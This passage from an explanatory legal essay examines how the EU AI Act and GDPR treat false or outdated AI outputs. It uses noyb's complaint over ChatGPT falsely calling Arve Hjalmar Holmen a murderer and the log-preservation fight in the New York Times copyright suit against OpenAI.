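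If a high-risk system includes an agent with a memory store, a memory rewrite that could create a risk would arguably be an event the Act requires to be logged, but the Act doesn't specify whether the log must contain the old text. A company that relied on a hosted service's version history would also have to check how long that history lasts, since Anthropic, for example, promises in its guide to keep older versions for only 30 days. Most customer service agents aren't high-risk, so these logging duties wouldn't cover a wrong refund.

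### What accuracy and erasure mean for an old output

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about identifiable people whether or not AI produced it. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct false data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance with an added statement.

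Whether data is accurate depends on what it is for. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate can't use data protection law to correct his wrong answers afterwards, because the answers are meant to show what he knew on the day, including his mistakes. But the record would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers.

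The same reasoning applies to the benefits case. Once the office knows the applicant's real income, it is still true that version 1 scored the application 48 on 3 March, but false that the application is worth 48 points. Superseding the score corrects the false claim and keeps the original record readable, so the duty of accuracy doesn't by itself require overwriting.

Article 17 goes further and gives people a right to erasure when the organisation no longer needs their data, when they withdraw the consent on which its use depended, or when the organisation has used the data unlawfully. The exceptions include data needed for freedom of expression, for some research and archiving, to meet legal duties under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim.

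Article 18 provides for restriction, an alternative to keeping the data in use or erasing it. The organisation continues to store the data but may use it only for a few purposes, including legal claims. A person can ask for restriction while the organisation checks a disputed fact, or when the organisation no longer needs the data but she needs it as evidence.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

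Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed on his behalf, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. When he complained to OpenAI, he received a standard reply.

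On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate answers about Holmen. It also asked the authority to limit OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports noyb's view that the false information nevertheless remained in the system. This is clearly true of the stored conversation, to which the complaint gives a permanent link, but less certain for the language model. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks explain in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a model that invents a fact generates something new rather than repeating a mistake from its training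 data. The model may therefore contain no sentence about Holmen to find and delete.

In an earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, a public figure wanted OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong date of birth. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* reports that OpenAI claimed it could block the date on certain prompts but not change it in the system. A block stops some repetitions of the error, but a differently worded question might get around it.

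Jansen and Meyerdierks raise the preliminary legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. They think this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a strong case on that test because the answer used his full name and real details and read like a news summary.

In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint was filed, noyb still listed it as pending. The latest entry in noyb's case log, dated 30 June 2025, is an update from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which now leads the case. To avoid having Ireland lead, the complaint had named OpenAI's American company as the respondent and argued that the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real control over the model.

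### One request while a dispute is pending

Deleting the false output, as noyb requested, would remove the best proof that OpenAI's system produced it. Holmen has the text, which the complaint quotes in full, but OpenAI's copy could also confirm when the output was produced and by which model version. The temporary limit that noyb also requested would protect him without destroying that copy.

An invented case shows how the rights work together after a false statement has harmed someone. Lund, a teacher in Norway, applies for a job at a school. On 4 May the head asks a chatbot about him, and it falsely answers that he has a conviction for fraud. She copies the answer into his application file, forwards it to a second school and rejects him. Lund sues over the lost job and asks the school and the chatbot's provider to correct the statement.

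| Where the false statement is | What should happen while the lawsuit is pending |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's future answers | The provider takes reasonable steps to stop the statement now, and records what it changed and when |
| The stored conversation of 4 May | The school and the provider restrict their copies, so that the text is available for the lawsuit but not for other decisions about Lund |
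| The application file | The school adds a dated correction that he has no conviction, and marks the chatbot's answer as false |
| The copy at the second school | The first school passes on the correction, as Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires |

If Lund instead demands that the school erase everything immediately, the school can keep the text it needs to defend itself. The lawsuit doesn't justify keeping unrelated data or consulting the false conviction when he applies again. Once the case and any appeal are over, that exception ends, and the school should delete the text unless it has another lawful reason to keep it.

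Lund has at least as much reason as the school to preserve the conversation. Without that record, the school could claim it rejected him for lack of experience, and the provider could deny that its chatbot mentioned fraud.

### The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations

The OpenAI dispute raised the same problem for millions of people who were not part of the lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers joined later. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduced their articles in its answers. ChatGPT's output logs are direct evidence of this, and OpenAI was deleting some of them, partly because users had asked it to.

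Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. At a hearing in January 2025, she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would save them without an order, and the publishers had given her reason to think the number of deleted conversations was significant. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied from that day, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

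OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later. It argued that the deleted conversations were irrelevant, because it had kept tens of billions of others and nobody had shown that the deleted ones were different. It also argued that saving them was out of proportion to the needs of the case, given the engineering work required and the effect on its users' privacy. On 16 May Wang left the order in place but invited both sides to address these points at a hearing on 27 May, and to suggest limits.

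She illustrated her concern with a hypothetical user who had found a way to get paywalled New York Times articles from ChatGPT. The user hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. The conversations most useful to the publishers would then be the most likely to disappear.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose users delete 10,000 of every million conversations, or 1%. If one in every 10,000 of the remaining 990,000 reproduces an article, the retained logs contain 99 copies. If the deleted conversations reproduce articles at the same rate, only one copy is lost. But if one in every 100 of them does, 100 copies are lost, more than the retained logs contain.

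### Privacy against accountability

The first privacy objection to the order is that it covered people who were not parties to the lawsuit. They may have asked ChatGPT about an illness, a debt or a divorce, then deleted the conversation because the product allowed it. Very few of those conversations could have been related to newspaper articles. A stored copy can leak, and lawyers in other disputes may ask for it. Removing names offers limited protection when people have typed other identifying details into the conversation. The order also took effect before Wang had decided whether the deleted conversations mattered, and it had no end date.

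The accountability argument starts with OpenAI's control of the evidence against itself. Outsiders can't recover a deleted conversation by asking the same question again, and a court can't restore it if it turns out to be important. If the data is kept, the court can still order its deletion once it proves irrelevant. Without the logs, the publishers would have to take OpenAI's word that the deleted conversations were ordinary. People harmed by an AI system in other ways, like Lund, would have the same difficulty if its provider could delete the outputs once a dispute began.

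A sample could have served both interests better. In the invented calculation, a random 10,000 deleted conversations would contain about 100 copied articles if Wang's concern was right, and about one if OpenAI was right. An independent expert could check the sample without OpenAI storing every deleted conversation for months. This would still override some users' wishes, and the expert would need access to conversations those users thought were gone.

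The order also required OpenAI to keep European users' data that the GDPR may have required it to delete, as Campbell (2026) explains in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. The exception for legal claims might apply better, but it covers only what is necessary for the claim. OpenAI would have found it hard to show that a copyright case in New York required every conversation that Europeans had deleted.

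### How the order ended, and what happened next

The two sides ended the preservation duty by agreement, so no court decided which law should prevail. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from having to save logs deleted from 26 September onwards. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

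OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that users returned to normal when the duty to keep data ended, but adds that the newspaper still wanted it to keep a set of data from April to September 2025. Americans who deleted conversations that summer therefore had less protection than Europeans who did the same.

The preservation order came too late to answer Wang's question about earlier deletions. She later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised conversations. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, these date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude deleted and temporary chats. The conversations saved under the preservation order can't replace those missing chats because they come from 2025. Comparing the deleted and kept conversations from 2025 could show whether they differed in kind, but not what earlier users had deleted.

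Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs. The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Because of the filter, asking ChatGPT the same questions now would make past copying look rarer than it was.

The publishers also complained about logs that OpenAI had kept but compressed. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* quotes their claim that the company did this to "tens of billions" of conversations on 24 occasions, making them unsearchable. Compressed logs still exist, but they are of little use in a lawsuit if nobody can search them. The FDA's rules require "accurate and ready retrieval" of records for as long as a company must keep them. Wang's May 2025 order required OpenAI to preserve and segregate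 the data but did not mention searches.

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI went on deleting logs after the order and misled the court for two years about its ability to search its data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The public version of their brief redacts much of the testimony behind these claims. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs contained "substantial and systematic" copying. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, the harshest penalties require proof that a party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, so an ordinary deletion schedule would not be enough.

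OpenAI denies the allegations. A spokesperson called them "blatantly false" and accused the newspaper of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). OpenAI told the court on 14 August that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). By September the New York Times had asked for a ruling on the copyright claims without a trial (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*), and the sanctions request was apparently still undecided.
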